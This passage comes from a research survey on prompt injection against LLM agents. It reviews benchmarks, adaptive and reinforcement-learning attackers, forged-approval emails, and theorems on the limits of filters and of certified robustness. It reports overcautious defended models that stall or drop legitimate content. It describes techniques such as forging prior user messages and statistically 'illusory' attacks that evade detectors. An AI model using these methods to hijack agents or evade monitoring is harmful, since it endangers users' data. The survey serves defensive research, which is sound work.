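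Scoring data-stealing attacks in two stages gives a rough measure of severity. With the benchmark's original injections, DeepSeek-V4-Flash looked up the private data in 18.75% of the data-stealing cases but sent it in only 4.69%. A score based only on the final step would miss the roughly 14% of cases in which the model looked up the data but didn't send it.

LLMail-Inject came out of a public contest in which people wrote emails that tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message of their choosing. Contestants could revise their attempts when a defence stopped them, so the attacks come from people who were adapting to the defences, whereas AgentDojo and InjecAgent supply fixed lists of attacks.

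A benchmark's user tasks affect the results as much as its attacks do. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI around five kinds of context-dependent task, in which the agent must take some of its instructions from what it reads. They tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast all at once. Some had looked good on earlier benchmarks because they kept the agent from using outside text, which barely hurts performance when the user's request already contains everything the agent needs.

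### What a fixed list of attacks can show

Let *A* be the list of injections in a benchmark, and *P* the set of all texts an attacker could write. Since *A* is part of *P*,

largest Cost(π under p) for p in A ≤ largest Cost(π under p) for p in P

A high rate therefore shows that an agent is unsafe, because at least one listed attack breaks the limit κ. A low rate shows only that the listed attacks failed, and the worst case could still be anywhere between the measured rate and 100%. Testing more cases makes the estimate for those attacks more precise but gives no information about texts that aren't on the list.

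Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on injection attacks used automated methods to optimise the attack text, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on fixed templates. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes by building adaptive attacks on top of AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, and testing ten defences with five models.

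A separate language model revised each injection over six rounds. Its only feedback was the number of user requests on which the injection had succeeded, and it had no information about which defence was in use. Each injection had to use the same text for all the requests that would lead an agent to read it.

The results for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, are too old to show how current models behave, but they show how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adaptive attack had an ASR of 28.0%. The ASR also rose with two other filters, from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% with ProtectAI.

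On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without any defence, so every defence tested on that model, even one that did nothing, would have scored nearly perfectly.

The strictest defences also reduced ordinary performance. When there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. An evaluation that reports only the attack success rate would not show this loss, and even a filter that deleted all text would score well on it.

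Some defences did little worse against the adaptive attack. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a filter on the available tools held the ASR on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.4% under both fixed and optimised injections. Such defences limit what the agent can do, so rewording the attack helps less.

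Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to the agent. They sorted user tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specifies the action and every detail, such as a new address. In the second, the user specifies the action but the agent must look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill. In the third, the agent must find out what to do, for example from a to-do list on a web page. Without a defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the third group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two.

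PIGuard didn't remove this difference. Under the adaptive attack, the ASR was 54.2% when the agent had to find out what to do and 17.3% when the request stated everything. An overall ASR depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, so an agent whose users often let it choose what to do may have a much higher ASR in use than on the benchmark. The request to the email assistant, to answer whatever needs an answer, belongs in the third group.

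The same weakness appeared earlier in image recognition, where many defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Adaptive tests also stop before trying every possible attack, so their results are only a lower limit on the worst case.

### Attackers that learn

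Three recent systems approach the attacker's MDP by training an attacker with reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues did with simulated robots. In RL-Hammer (2025), PISmith (2026) and AutoInject (the method in *Learning to Inject*), the attacker produces injections and earns a reward when one works.

A learned attacker may miss the best attack because it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. It also gets little information from a robust agent. If an injection works once in a thousand runs, almost every run will fail, and a text that nearly worked will get the same result as one the agent ignored.

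Many automated attacks therefore use a more detailed score. Hofer and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how willing the agent seemed, in its first response, to go along with the attacker. This rating has the same role as the critics in Liu and colleagues' attacks, and it was also inaccurate. It identified every successful attack, but only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it marked as successful actually were. An attacker guided by such a rating can waste much of its search on texts that don't work.

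Ma and colleagues compared their attack with RL-Hammer, PISmith and two other methods on GPT-4o-mini, giving each the same number of trial runs against the agent. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 52.4% of the time and the best of the others 23.1%. With the PIGuard defence, the rates were 28.0% and 18.1%. PISmith matched their attack against one defence, and another method beat it against DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan. The limit on trial runs favours methods that revise a few texts over those that have to train a model, so a reinforcement learning attacker might do better with more runs.

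Attacks get the strongest results when the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and has large amounts of computing power, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) assumed. According to Ma and colleagues, that paper's attacks brought the attack success rate for many published defences back above 90%. People often helped to produce the attacks, so the test is hard to repeat on the same terms for a new defence.

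Hofer and colleagues tested two automated attacks on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. The first used the model's internal calculations to choose individual tokens, and usually produced nonsensical strings. In the second, a language model wrote and revised readable text without access to the agent's internals. On Qwen3-4B, the readable attacks succeeded in 45.2% of cases and the token-based ones in 24.1%.

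In a further test on two of the four settings, choosing tokens at random worked about as well as following the model's gradients, which are meant to show which change would help most. The attack success rate was about 33% with random choices and 25% with gradients. The attacks on robots could improve an observation by small steps in a useful direction, but such directions seem to help little with text.

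GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The readable attacks had an ASR of 4.5% when the attacker prepared a text for each pair of tasks, and 4.7% when it prepared one text for many tasks. An attacker who knows the task can always use the general text, so the best attack for each pair should do at least as well. The small difference in the other direction could be chance, but it suggests that the search for individual tasks stopped well short of the best attack.

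The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which model writes the attack. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the general text, the ASR against GPT-5 was 0.4%, about a twelfth of the rate when GPT-5 wrote it. A test result can therefore come to understate the risk as attackers get access to better models, even if the agent hasn't changed.

The general text never succeeded against GPT-5 in the Travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues had left out when preparing the text. Token-based injections that worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in fewer than 2% of cases on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who can practise only on a small public model is thus much weaker than one who can query the target.

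Chen and colleagues' results show that fixed attacks can even mislead researchers about which benchmark is harder. With the original injections, attacks on all four of their models succeeded less often on InjecAgent (0% to 3.6%) than on AgentDojo (11.6% to 32.9%). With optimised injections, the order reversed for all four models, and the ASR on InjecAgent rose to between 33% and 90%. Chen and colleagues used different language models to optimise the attacks on the two benchmarks, which may account for some of the change. But the original rates on InjecAgent were clearly low because the attacks were weak.

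They also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they ran with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax instead of Claude. The refined injections fully succeeded on five of nine targets. The sample is small, but it shows that the defences built into a commercial agent may not be enough to protect a different model.

### Injections that stay close to the task

In most benchmarks, the attacker's goals have little to do with what the user wants. In *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead aims for a result that looks like a normal answer to the user's request. In one example, the user wants to set up a recurring payment. With a standard injection, the attacker tries to get the agent to change the user's password, while with a near-target injection, the attacker tries to get it to set up the same payment with a date one day late, or for 51 instead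 of 50.

Gong and colleagues tested two overlapping kinds of goal, making the result incorrect and making it harmful, for example by adding a harmful action to otherwise correct work. They prepared the injections in advance and used the same ones on every model, with three attempts per case. An attempt did not count if the agent had made the same mistake without an injection. This rule resembles Liu and colleagues' measure of effectiveness.

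The table shows AgentDojo results for six models, tested as agents with no added defences. The first number in each cell is the ASR for one attempt, and the second is ASR@3, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | AgentDojo's own goals | Incorrect results | Harmful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% / 2.3% | 13.7% / 32.4% | 2.1% / 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% / 1.5% | 5.4% / 10.9% | 2.1% / 4.1% |
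| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% / 1.5% | 3.4% / 7.5% | 1.4% / 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% / 4.4% | 13.1% / 27.6% | 5.7% / 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% / 5.9% | 16.4% / 32.2% | 4.2% / 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% / 1.5% | 6.2% / 16.4% | 3.5% / 8.3% |

Every model was more vulnerable to the near-target injections. The increase was large for incorrect results but often small for harmful ones, with only a few more cases for some models. A seventh model, which Meta had trained to resist injection, showed the same pattern.

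The choice of goal also changed which model looked safest. On a separate set of tasks without tools, such as answering questions about a document, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest ASR@3 for incorrect results (9.6%), and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest for harmful results (4.1%). When completing code, GPT-5.6 Sol never followed the standard injections, but in 56.6% of cases at least one of three attempts got it to write an incorrect line.

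These comparisons don't prove that staying close to the task makes a given attack more effective. The model that wrote the near-target injections had seen the user's request and a correct answer, but a stranger sending an email would have seen neither. The success tests also differed, since most near-target attacks on agents needed only the right tool call to succeed, whereas AgentDojo's own checks require a change in the environment. Gong and colleagues say their results don't show whether an attacker with a fixed goal would gain from this approach.

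Other evidence suggests that injections might work better when the attacker's task is similar to the user's. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to ignore text that claimed authority over it, and that the successful injections worked with the user's task. Chen and colleagues suggest that their attacks did best in Banking and Slack because the attacker's goals there look more like ordinary requests. Neither study isolated this effect by changing only how similar the two tasks were.

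Near-target injections resemble the maximum-reward attack, because someone who checks only whether the work appears to be done could miss both. But the maximum-reward attack causes violations by raising the agent's reward, while near-target injections lower the true reward by producing incorrect results. For example, a payment on the wrong date earns the agent less reward because it isn't what the user wanted. It may not break a rule, though, unless the designer has made one about dates.

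Attacks that aim for harmful results can come closer. In another of Gong and colleagues' examples, the agent writes an accurate announcement but includes a private telephone number that the user wanted left out. The agent completes the main task but breaks a rule, so the attack would be stealthy if the reward covers only the announcement's accuracy. But including the number doesn't help the agent write the announcement, whereas in Liu and colleagues' Run task, the car earned more reward because it broke the speed limit. Gong and colleagues also didn't measure how often the agent completed the rest of the user's task, so we can't tell from their success rates how many of the attacks were stealthy.

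The attack in *AutoDojo* searches for the text that makes the attacker's task succeed most often, which is another difference from the maximum-reward attack. If that task breaks the rule, the attack approximates a maximum-cost attack. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* combines the aims of both attacks, because its reward depends on both the attacker's task and the user's task.

A proper test of the maximum-reward attack would need tasks in which a rule prevents the agent from finishing some of its work. The email assistant, for example, fails some tasks while it waits for approval. The experimenters would search for text that raises the completion rate, without rewarding the attacker for leaks, and then count the leaks. An increase in leaks would support the theory much more directly than either benchmark does.

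### Repeated attempts and current models

An attacker can usually send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If attempts were independent and *q* = 0.01, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with 63% probability. In practice, attempts on the same case are not independent, since some tasks are easy to attack and others very hard. If attacks always succeeded on one case in a hundred and never on the rest, the ASR would stay at 1% however often the attacker tried.

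Rates that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 show how much an attack's success can depend on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reported that an attack on the model while it was operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 90% after 12 attempts, so some cases were much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

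Results can also depend on how researchers count attempts. Hofer and colleagues report that their general text compromised GPT-5 on 30% of task pairs within four attempts, although its average ASR was 4.7%. Four single runs at that average could compromise at most about 19% of pairs. The researchers prepared four injections and ran each six times, so the 30% evidently reflects more than four runs. The number of hostile messages the agent reads matters more to a user than the number of times the attacker started a new search.

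Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a September document on the model's abilities and safety tests, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Anthropic ran the coding and computer-use agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. It also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer models.

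Gong and colleagues' results from September are more useful for comparing companies, because every model faced the same injections and the same number of attempts. But they turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and set it to low for the other four models in the table, so the differences between models may partly reflect these settings. They also tested the models without added defences, and a complete product might do better.

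Attacks that had one attempt at AgentDojo's own goals succeeded less than 1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Near-target injections that aimed for harmful results succeeded between 1.4% and 2.1% of the time. If every success counted as a leak, all three models would meet the email assistant's limit of one leak in a hundred runs on the first test and miss it on the second, although the sample is too small to be sure of differences of about one percentage point.

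## Can any agent be safe against every injection?

Further training might bring the attack success rates on these benchmarks close to zero, but even a better model cannot tell an attacker's message from an honest one when the two are identical. The theory of observation attacks shows how this limits an agent that has to follow a rule.

### When a forged email matches a genuine one

If the adversary in an SA-MDP can show the agent the same observation *o* in two true states, the agent takes each action with the same probability π(a | o) in both. This is why the three-state example had no optimal policy.

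Suppose department heads can approve sending documents outside the company. An email asks the assistant to send a contract to a customer and says the department head has approved it. This is true in 99 of every 100 such emails. The other comes from an attacker who has copied the usual wording, and the assistant has no other information about the approval. Acting on a forged approval has a cost of 1, and the company accepts an expected cost of 0.001 per email.

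Let *q* be the probability that the assistant sends the contract. It has to use the same *q* for genuine and forged emails, so

expected cost per email = 0.01 × q ≤ 0.001, and therefore q ≤ 0.1

Out of 1,000 emails, the assistant can act on about 99 of the 990 genuine requests and 1 of the 10 forged ones. It refuses the other 891 genuine requests, which is 90% of all the genuine ones. A more capable model would face the same limit, because nothing in the text helps distinguish genuine requests from forged ones.

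The larger the share of forged emails, the lower *q* must be. If half the emails are forged, *q* can be at most 0.002. If the limit has to hold even for an email that is certainly forged, *q* can be at most 0.001. Attackers can therefore stop the assistant from doing useful work without obtaining a document.

In practice, forged emails may differ slightly from genuine ones. The assistant's probability of acting on a genuine email can exceed its probability of acting on a forged one by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and forged emails. If this distance is 0.5 and the assistant acts on 10% of forged requests, it can act on at most 60% of genuine ones. An attacker who has seen genuine emails can reduce the distance by copying them.

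The conflict disappears if the assistant can look up approvals in a record that only department heads can write to. Genuine and forged requests then lead to different observations, and the assistant can send the contract only when the record contains an approval. The check can be imperfect. If it wrongly confirms 5% of forged approvals and the assistant acts on every confirmed request, the expected cost is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, half the limit.

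### Contextual integrity

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generalize from cases like this. They object to the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, because a false statement of approval contains no instruction. An agent that ignored every statement of approval would also ignore the true ones.

Their alternative comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to pass on information. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor, but not from the doctor to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (whose information it is), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition for passing it on, such as consent).

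Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply these parameters to an agent's actions. When the assistant sends the contract, the sender is whoever made the request, the receiver is the customer, the subject is the company, the type of information is a signed contract, and the transmission principle is the department head's approval. An attacker gives one parameter a false value that, if true, would make the action appropriate. For example, text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and a forged approval falsifies the transmission principle.

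An agent can also get all five parameters right and still misjudge whether an action is legitimate. Suppose an email asks for a quick confirmation because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Whether replying serves the user's interests or falls for an attack depends on whether this claim is true.

Their theorem covers any two states in which the agent observes the same thing, where an action is appropriate in one state and an attacker has produced the other. For every policy,

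Pr(act in the attacked state) + Pr(refuse in the genuine state) = 1

In the contract example, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.9. One of the two errors always has a probability of at least one half, though the designer can choose which one.

The theorem doesn't prove that such a pair of states exists for a given agent, and if one does exist, a trustworthy check that tells the two states apart removes the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that some pairs will always remain, because attackers can invent any number of contexts and each check covers only some claims. Their argument is plausible for an agent with broad duties, but less convincing for an assistant whose only restricted action is sending documents, since a single record of approvals could cover its whole rule.

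### Tests with false claims of approval

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails in which the two versions differed by one clause. For example, one version might falsely state that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other might state that an automated reply would be fine.

They ran two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on these emails. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless email, so guessing gives 0.5. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. Neither detector was given the user's request, and the researchers had kept the usual injection vocabulary out of the emails. A detector that could compare the email with the request might do better.

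They then tested two models on requests that called only for reading or summarising, so any reply the assistant sent exceeded the user's request. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false authorisation. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. The false authorisation explains little of this, because the models also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the emails without one.

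The defended model, SecAlign, was also worse at reporting attacks. Neither model sent any email in response to 4,300 injections from LLMail-Inject, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections as suspicious, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

In the most successful attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant based on the same model and revised them after each failure. The original emails had led to an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, and with up to 45 emails per scenario, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common strategy was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the model treated as the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged against assistants based on other models, leading to the unauthorised reply in 92.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 63.3% for GPT-5.4.

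All four models now have successors that may behave differently. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which gave it an advantage. The prompt instructed the assistant to reply without asking the user whenever it judged a reply appropriate, which discouraged the only check that could have exposed the forgery. The harm was usually mild, since many of the replies were routine confirmations.

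Some failures occurred without any attacker. In 100 email threads, a colleague's message asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to contact an outsider, which nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Clear rules can therefore prevent many errors, but they can't stop an attacker who falsely claims that a rule's condition has been met.

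Agents also did better after seeing what the user normally allows. Without this history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond its permission, compared with 7.0% after it had handled up to ten permitted ones. Gemini 3 Pro improved less, from 32.2% to 24.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who influences the early requests could use this history to make later ones seem normal.

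### Attacks that look statistically normal

Even if no single email looks wrong, an operator might hope to notice an attack from unusual patterns over time. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attackers who avoid creating such patterns. Liu and colleagues had called an attack stealthy if the agent's reward didn't fall. An illusory attack instead keeps the agent's observations and actions statistically close to normal. The attacker minimises the agent's reward subject to

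KL(normal sequences ‖ attacked sequences) ≤ ε

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions. If ε = 0, the distributions are identical and no statistical test can do better than guessing.

This constraint limits the damage. In one example, the environment starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise, and the agent has one chance to choose the right action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent could notice that it sees A in two thirds of runs. To keep the frequencies normal, the attacker reports B whenever the state is A, and reports A in half of the runs where the state is B. The agent sees A in a third of runs, as usual, and its average reward is 1/6.

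Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. A detector with a false alarm rate of 3% caught nearly all ordinary observation attacks but few of the illusory ones. In a study with ten people, participants found videos of ordinary attacks suspicious but judged illusory attacks about as suspicious as normal behaviour. Ten people are too few to establish that humans can't tell illusory attacks from normal behaviour.

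Forged emails may be even harder to notice in this way, because the attacker only has to add one to an inbox that already receives many like it. If a company gets about 100 approval emails a week and they arrive independently, the weekly count typically varies by about 10, so one more would not stand out. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend both improving detectors and protecting the channels through which an agent observes the world. A record of approvals that outsiders can't write to is one protected channel.

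### A theorem about filters

Two mathematical results from 2026 concern broader limits that don't depend on forged facts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They give each prompt a score for how badly the model would behave, and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no filter can have all of these properties:

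- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, meaning that it leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The theorem assumes that the score is continuous, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the set of prompts is connected (all in one piece). For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with each number as its own score and τ = 0.5. The filter must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, which is unsafe because it is not below the threshold. A filter that replaced every number from 0.5 upwards with 0 would make every prompt safe, but it would not be continuous, because its output would jump at 0.5.

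A computer has checked the proof, so the remaining question is whether the assumptions fit real prompts. The space of texts is not connected, because no continuous path leads from one email to another that differs by a word. When all points are separate, every filter is continuous, and a filter that replaces each unsafe prompt with a fixed safe one has all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues give an example of this with two prompts. They respond that any finite set of scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem holds. But the prompt that defeats the filter may then be a point that corresponds to no text, so nobody could send it.

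They also prove separately that, for finite sets of prompts, a filter that preserves utility and is complete must give the same output for at least two different prompts. A good filter should do this. For the email assistant, it would turn an inbox with an injection into the same inbox without it. Anyone who wants a record of attacks has to make it before the filter runs.

Even where the main theorem applies, it guarantees only that some prompt with a score of exactly τ gets through unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues advise designers to set τ so that letting such a prompt through is harmless. They also prove a stronger result, that some prompts stay above τ after filtering if the score rises steeply compared with how much the filter can lower it.

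They tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a grid that sorts prompts by how indirect they are and how much authority they claim. Simulated filters moved prompts between 82 cells of the grid. For one smooth filter, the theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, and so did 65 others. A filter that could make larger jumps, which the theorem doesn't cover, left no cell unsafe.

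The score also depends only on a prompt's text, so a forged approval and a genuine one with the same wording get the same score. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, in which no filter, continuous or not, could tell the two apart without more information.

### A theorem about shared embeddings

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) bases its argument on how a model represents text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same whether the token comes from the developer or a stranger. The argument doesn't require a connected space, so it applies to ordinary text.

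One proposed requirement is that a model's decisions about refusing requests, calling tools or storing notes depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on its wording or encoding. According to one theorem, no mechanism inside a shared-embedding model can guarantee this for all inputs if the model relies only on training to separate trusted from untrusted text.

The proof first considers how well anyone could tell the source of some text from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

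½ × (1 − D_TV)

where D_TV is the total variation distance between their representations. A distance of 0.98 would give an error rate of 1%. For single tokens, some error is unavoidable, because a word like "the" has the same embedding everywhere. In later layers, the model has combined each token with its surroundings, and Pant and colleagues have to assume that the representations still overlap. They measured the difference between the two kinds of text in Llama 3.1 8B, but their measure can be moderate even for distributions that don't overlap at all.

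Next, they point out that untrusted text affects the model's decisions, as it must for the model to be useful. Finally, they argue that people can reword a text in endless ways but training covers only a finite number, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on a new wording.

This is correct, but it doesn't imply the proof's conclusion that the model must fail on some wording. A model can behave correctly on texts it never saw in training. For example, a model that refused every tool call would have the desired property despite its shared embeddings, although it would be useless as an agent. The argument shows only that finite training doesn't guarantee the property.

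The property also differs from resistance to injection. An assistant that obeyed every injected command, however an attacker worded it, would satisfy it.

Pant and colleagues tried five known attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and wording of the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't strictly violate their property. They also exclude systems in which a component outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

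### Imperfect and inadequate agents

If every model fails on some text, whether a model is still good enough depends on the limit κ. With κ = 0, any failure that has a nonzero chance of occurring breaks the constraint. With κ = 0.001, the designer needs to know how often failures occur. Neither theorem gives that rate for a real agent, so neither distinguishes a model that fails on one attack in a million from one that fails on every second attack. The argument about forged approvals is more useful to a designer, because it shows that the assistant can act on at most 10% of genuine requests.

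An imperfect agent is more likely to be inadequate if the limit must hold for the worst text an attacker could send. An agent that always leaks a document after reading one particular passage breaks that limit, even if every other passage is harmless. In practice, the agent's safety depends on how hard that passage is to find. Neither theorem measures this difficulty, and benchmarks measure it only for particular attackers with limited budgets.

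### When the agent knows which text to trust

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) define prompt injection more narrowly in *SecPO*. They assume that the agent receives labels showing which parts of its input to trust, and they exclude cases in which it has to work this out from context, citing Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. Under this definition, the same words from a user and from an attacker arrive with different labels, so the agent's observations differ and the argument from identical observations doesn't apply.

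But someone still has to assign the labels. Chen and colleagues give an email from a person the user knows as an example of trusted input. If an attacker has taken over that person's account, the label is wrong. If the company instead labels all email as untrusted, the assistant never acts on emailed approvals, even the 99 in 100 that are genuine. A labelling system can do better than the model only if it has evidence the model lacks, such as a digital signature.

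Even with correct labels, an agent must also decide what to do with useful instructions in untrusted text. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to change a password. A tool's output contains an instruction to enter a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its other tools. The original model retrieved the code and finished the task. A version trained to resist injection stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish without help.

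Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to training that repeatedly penalises following injected instructions but rarely rewards following legitimate ones. Their method trains the model to act as it would if only the injection were removed from the tool output. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered the model's ordinary utility by 1 percentage point. An earlier defence achieved the same attack success rate but lowered utility by 7 points. The attacks were not adapted to either defence.

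Sometimes an agent needs to keep an instruction as content without following it, for example when it translates a letter that contains a request. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how well models keep such instructions as content and how well they avoid following them. In one task, they inserted a question about which state Stanford is in into a text, then asked a model to list the universities in that text. A model that answered "California" had followed the inserted text, while one that left Stanford off the list had ignored it. The correct response included Stanford in the list and did not answer the question.

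None of the 48 configurations tested did well on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B ignored the inserted text in only 3.5% of cases but followed it in 52.2%. With SecAlign training, it followed the text in 0.7% of cases but ignored it in 29.0%. Unlike the conflict over forged approvals, this trade-off isn't logically necessary, since a model could give the correct response every time.

Hermon and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on how much damage each error does. Suppose one in 100 passages like these is hostile and following a harmless one does no damage. Then, at the measured rates, the SecAlign version is the better choice only if following a hostile passage does at least about 50 times as much damage as dropping a passage.

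Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to make an agent follow instructions in untrusted text only when the user's request authorises them. Successful attacks on their own defended model often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task. They expect some future attackers to supply only false information, such as an invented bug report, and leave the agent to conclude that it should act. The right response to such an attack is harder to specify, because the same report could deceive a person.

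## Can bounds for small perturbations be applied to injected text?

Robust reinforcement learning also offers certificates, which are proven limits on how badly an agent can behave under any attack in a stated set. Most assume an attack changes the agent's observation or response only a little, but an injected paragraph can change both a great deal.

### The cost bound in numbers

The bound that Liu and colleagues proved for a whole episode depends on the product *Lε*, which limits how much probability an attack can shift between actions at any step. Take an agent that never breaks its rule when nobody attacks it (κ = 0), with a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.9, and a highest one-step risk of 0.1. If *Lε* = 0.01, an attack can shift at most one percentage point of probability, and

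Cost under attack ≤ 2 × 0.01 × [10 + 3.6] × [0.1 + 9] ≈ 2.5

An agent that incurred the maximum cost at every step would have a discounted total of 10, so this seems to rule out three quarters of the possible harm. If an injection changes the action completely, *Lε* = 1 and

Cost under attack ≤ 2 × 1 × [10 + 360] × [0.1 + 9] ≈ 6,700

This says nothing, because no agent can have a cost above 10.

Even the first figure is less useful than it looks, because if no action carries more than a 10% risk of a violation, the expected cost is at most 0.1 per step and 1 in total, even for an agent that the attacker controls completely. The bound is more informative when a single action is certain to break the rule, such as sending the contract without approval. The one-step risk is then 1, the maximum possible cost is 10, and the bound for *Lε* = 0.01 is 2.7. The bound exceeds that maximum once *Lε*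 is above about 0.026.

The inequality still holds for injected text, because a large enough *L* always satisfies its smoothness assumption. But the bound is useful only if *Lε* is small. If a 50-word passage raises the probability of forwarding the contract from 0 to 1, *Lε* must be at least 1 under any measure of distance.

A sharper proof would not solve this. Suppose an attack changes the agent's action with probability at most *δ* at each step. The attacked run matches a normal one until the first changed action, so no violation can happen before then. Adding up the steps gives an expected cost of at most 0.92 for *δ* = 0.01, much better than 2.7. For *δ* = 1, the same calculation gives 10, the largest possible cost. Keeping the expected cost below 0.01 would require a *δ* of about 0.0001, or one changed action in 10,000.

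Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, give a newer bound on lost reward that uses the average over the states the agent visits instead of the worst state. The average is lower than the worst case when an attack can influence the agent only in rare situations. But with γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 182 times the average total variation distance, or 200 times once Zhang and colleagues' constant is corrected. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when that average is below about 0.05. An assistant that reads outside mail at one step in ten and follows any instructions in it already exceeds this, with an average of 0.1.

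### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing limits how much an agent's response can change when its input changes slightly. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Two similar images produce nearly the same mix of noisy copies, so the votes can't differ much, however the model works.

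Two papers from 2021 applied this approach to reinforcement learning. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) smoothed an agent's estimates of how much reward each action would bring. They proved a limit on how fast the smoothed estimates change as the observation changes, a kind of property that Liu and colleagues had to assume. For each state, this limit gives a radius within which no perturbation changes the chosen action. Smoothing with more noise makes the estimates steadier, but it also brings the estimates for the best and second-best actions closer together, which can shrink the radius.

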